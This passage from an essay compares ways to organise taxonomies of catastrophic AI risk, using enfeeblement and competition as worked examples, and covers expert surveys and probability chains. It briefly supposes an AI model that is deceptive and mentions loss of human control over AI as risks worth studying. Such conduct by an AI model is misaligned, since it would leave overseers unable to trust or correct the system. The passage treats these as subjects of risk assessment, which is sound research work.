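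Eticas doesn't completely separate the causal roles either. Its entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish in full, has a field for mechanisms but none for causes. The mechanisms listed include worse service for some groups and unequal access to jobs or credit. These are forms of the harm rather than steps that lead to it, so "mechanism" has a different meaning there. One of Eticas's main categories, governance, covers inadequate organisational structures and processes, which are mostly drivers.

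The taxonomy is for auditing particular systems, not for classifying catastrophes. Eticas has not yet published the category that covers overreliance, loss of skills and loss of human control, because it is still developing ways to test for them. An auditor can count how often a model leaks an address, but it would be much harder to measure how much one product contributes to a whole society's dependence on AI.

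The basic idea still works for catastrophes if the fields are different. Koessler and Schuett mention a typology by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues that describes a catastrophe by its origin, the way it grows and its "endgame", the final stage in which it becomes so destructive. Fields based on causal roles would give enfeeblement an entry like this one:

| Field | Enfeeblement |
|---|---|
| End state | People can't run essential services without AI and can't regain the ability |
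| Mechanisms | Delegation; loss of skills; fewer checks on AI systems |
| Drivers | Competition; convenience |
| Loop | Loss of skills leads to more delegation |
| Possible measure | Share of essential services that staff could run for a month without AI |

An entry for each end state, with separate fields for its drivers and mechanisms, keeps the whole path in one place and still lets readers search each field. A search for competition under "drivers" would find every end state it contributes to, so competition wouldn't need an entry of its own. The disadvantage is that somebody has to add any new finding about competition to every entry that lists it, unless the database stores each driver once and links to it.

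### Choosing between the designs

The ratings below are judgements about how the designs work, not results of a test with readers.

| Design | Upkeep | Loops | Surveys | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixed list | Easy | Missing | Poor | Easy to read but also to misread |
| Two linked lists | Moderate, or hard with every link | Missing, unless sources can link to sources | Good for harms | Fairly easy |
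| Factors set apart | Easy | Only in the text | Good for risks, less so for factors | Easiest |
| Pathway models | Hard | Visible | Good for one path at a time | Good for one story, poor for a large map |
| Separate fields | Hard | Possible in a field of their own | Good if each question uses one field | Better for searching than for reading |

Taxonomies need regular updates because AI changes quickly. Koessler and Schuett suggest reviewing them every three or six months and keeping at least two for catastrophic risks, since any one will probably miss something. They note that a Google DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. Eticas has retired 25 of its detailed entries, and its staff check by hand how the rest correspond to 18 other frameworks. A small team that chooses an elaborate design may end up with a taxonomy that is two years out of date.

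For a survey, the best design depends on the question. A list of end states is enough to ask which catastrophes experts expect, provided that the survey also asks how far they overlap. To find out how much a driver matters, it is better to ask about a pathway one step at a time. In the invented chain from a race to enfeeblement, four questions are enough:

1. How likely is a race?
2. How likely is a handover of key functions if there is a race?
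3. How likely is a handover if there isn't one?
4. How likely is irreversible enfeeblement after a handover?

The answers give both the total risk of 8.4%, without double counting, and the 2% that would remain without a race. This assumes that a race affects enfeeblement only by making a handover more likely. If a race also makes a handover harder to reverse, the fourth question needs two versions.

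Loops are harder to survey because dependence today affects delegation later. One solution is to ask about several dates, such as how likely heavy dependence is by 2035 if it has happened by 2030, and how likely if it hasn't. Koessler and Schuett also describe cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate the likelihood of each event alone and then again assuming each of the others happens. For 24 entries that would be 576 questions, too many for most experts to answer carefully. The answers would also show only which events go together, not which one causes the other.

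A clearer layout improves the questions experts are asked, but not their ability to predict the future. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the long-term accuracy of Delphi forecasts. Its participants judged 14 of 18 scenarios about the American mental health profession correctly over 30 years, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of how well experts can predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

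Non-specialists probably do best with a short list of risks and a separate section on what makes them worse. This format takes one sentence to explain, and readers don't have to follow arrows. For a slow failure, it would help to add one complete story with its steps in order. Grey and Segerie combine the two approaches by including one such story, the Production Web, in an appendix.

### When a mixed list is good enough

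Some experts would not consider a mixed list a mistake. Koessler and Schuett point out that a source of risk can have its own sources, so it often makes sense to assess it as an intermediate risk. They generally use "risk" for both the source and what it leads to. For example, a company can study whether its next model will be deceptive without first deciding which catastrophe deception might lead to.

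Gipiškis and colleagues proposed separate taxonomies for harms and sources, yet they conclude that a list's completeness matters more than its organisation. This is convincing for their purpose, because an engineer who uses the catalogue as a checklist needs to find every source of risk that applies to her product. Poor organisation would slow her down, but a missing entry may lead her to release a dangerous product.

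A plain mixed list is therefore good enough for brainstorming, checking whether a plan has missed anything, and recording what other people have written. It also works when the entries have little to do with one another, because the list leaves out few links. It is not good enough for adding up probabilities, ranking the entries or dividing a budget between them.

People often use a list for more than its authors intended, so adding two columns is a simple and worthwhile precaution. One column gives each entry's causal role, and the other gives what it leads to. Enfeeblement would be labelled "end state" in the first column. Competition would be labelled "driver", with enfeeblement among its possible results in the second. These columns can't show how strong a link is, and the authors would still have to specify which pathway they had in mind. But readers could see from the columns that they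 shouldn't add the probabilities of competition and enfeeblement.
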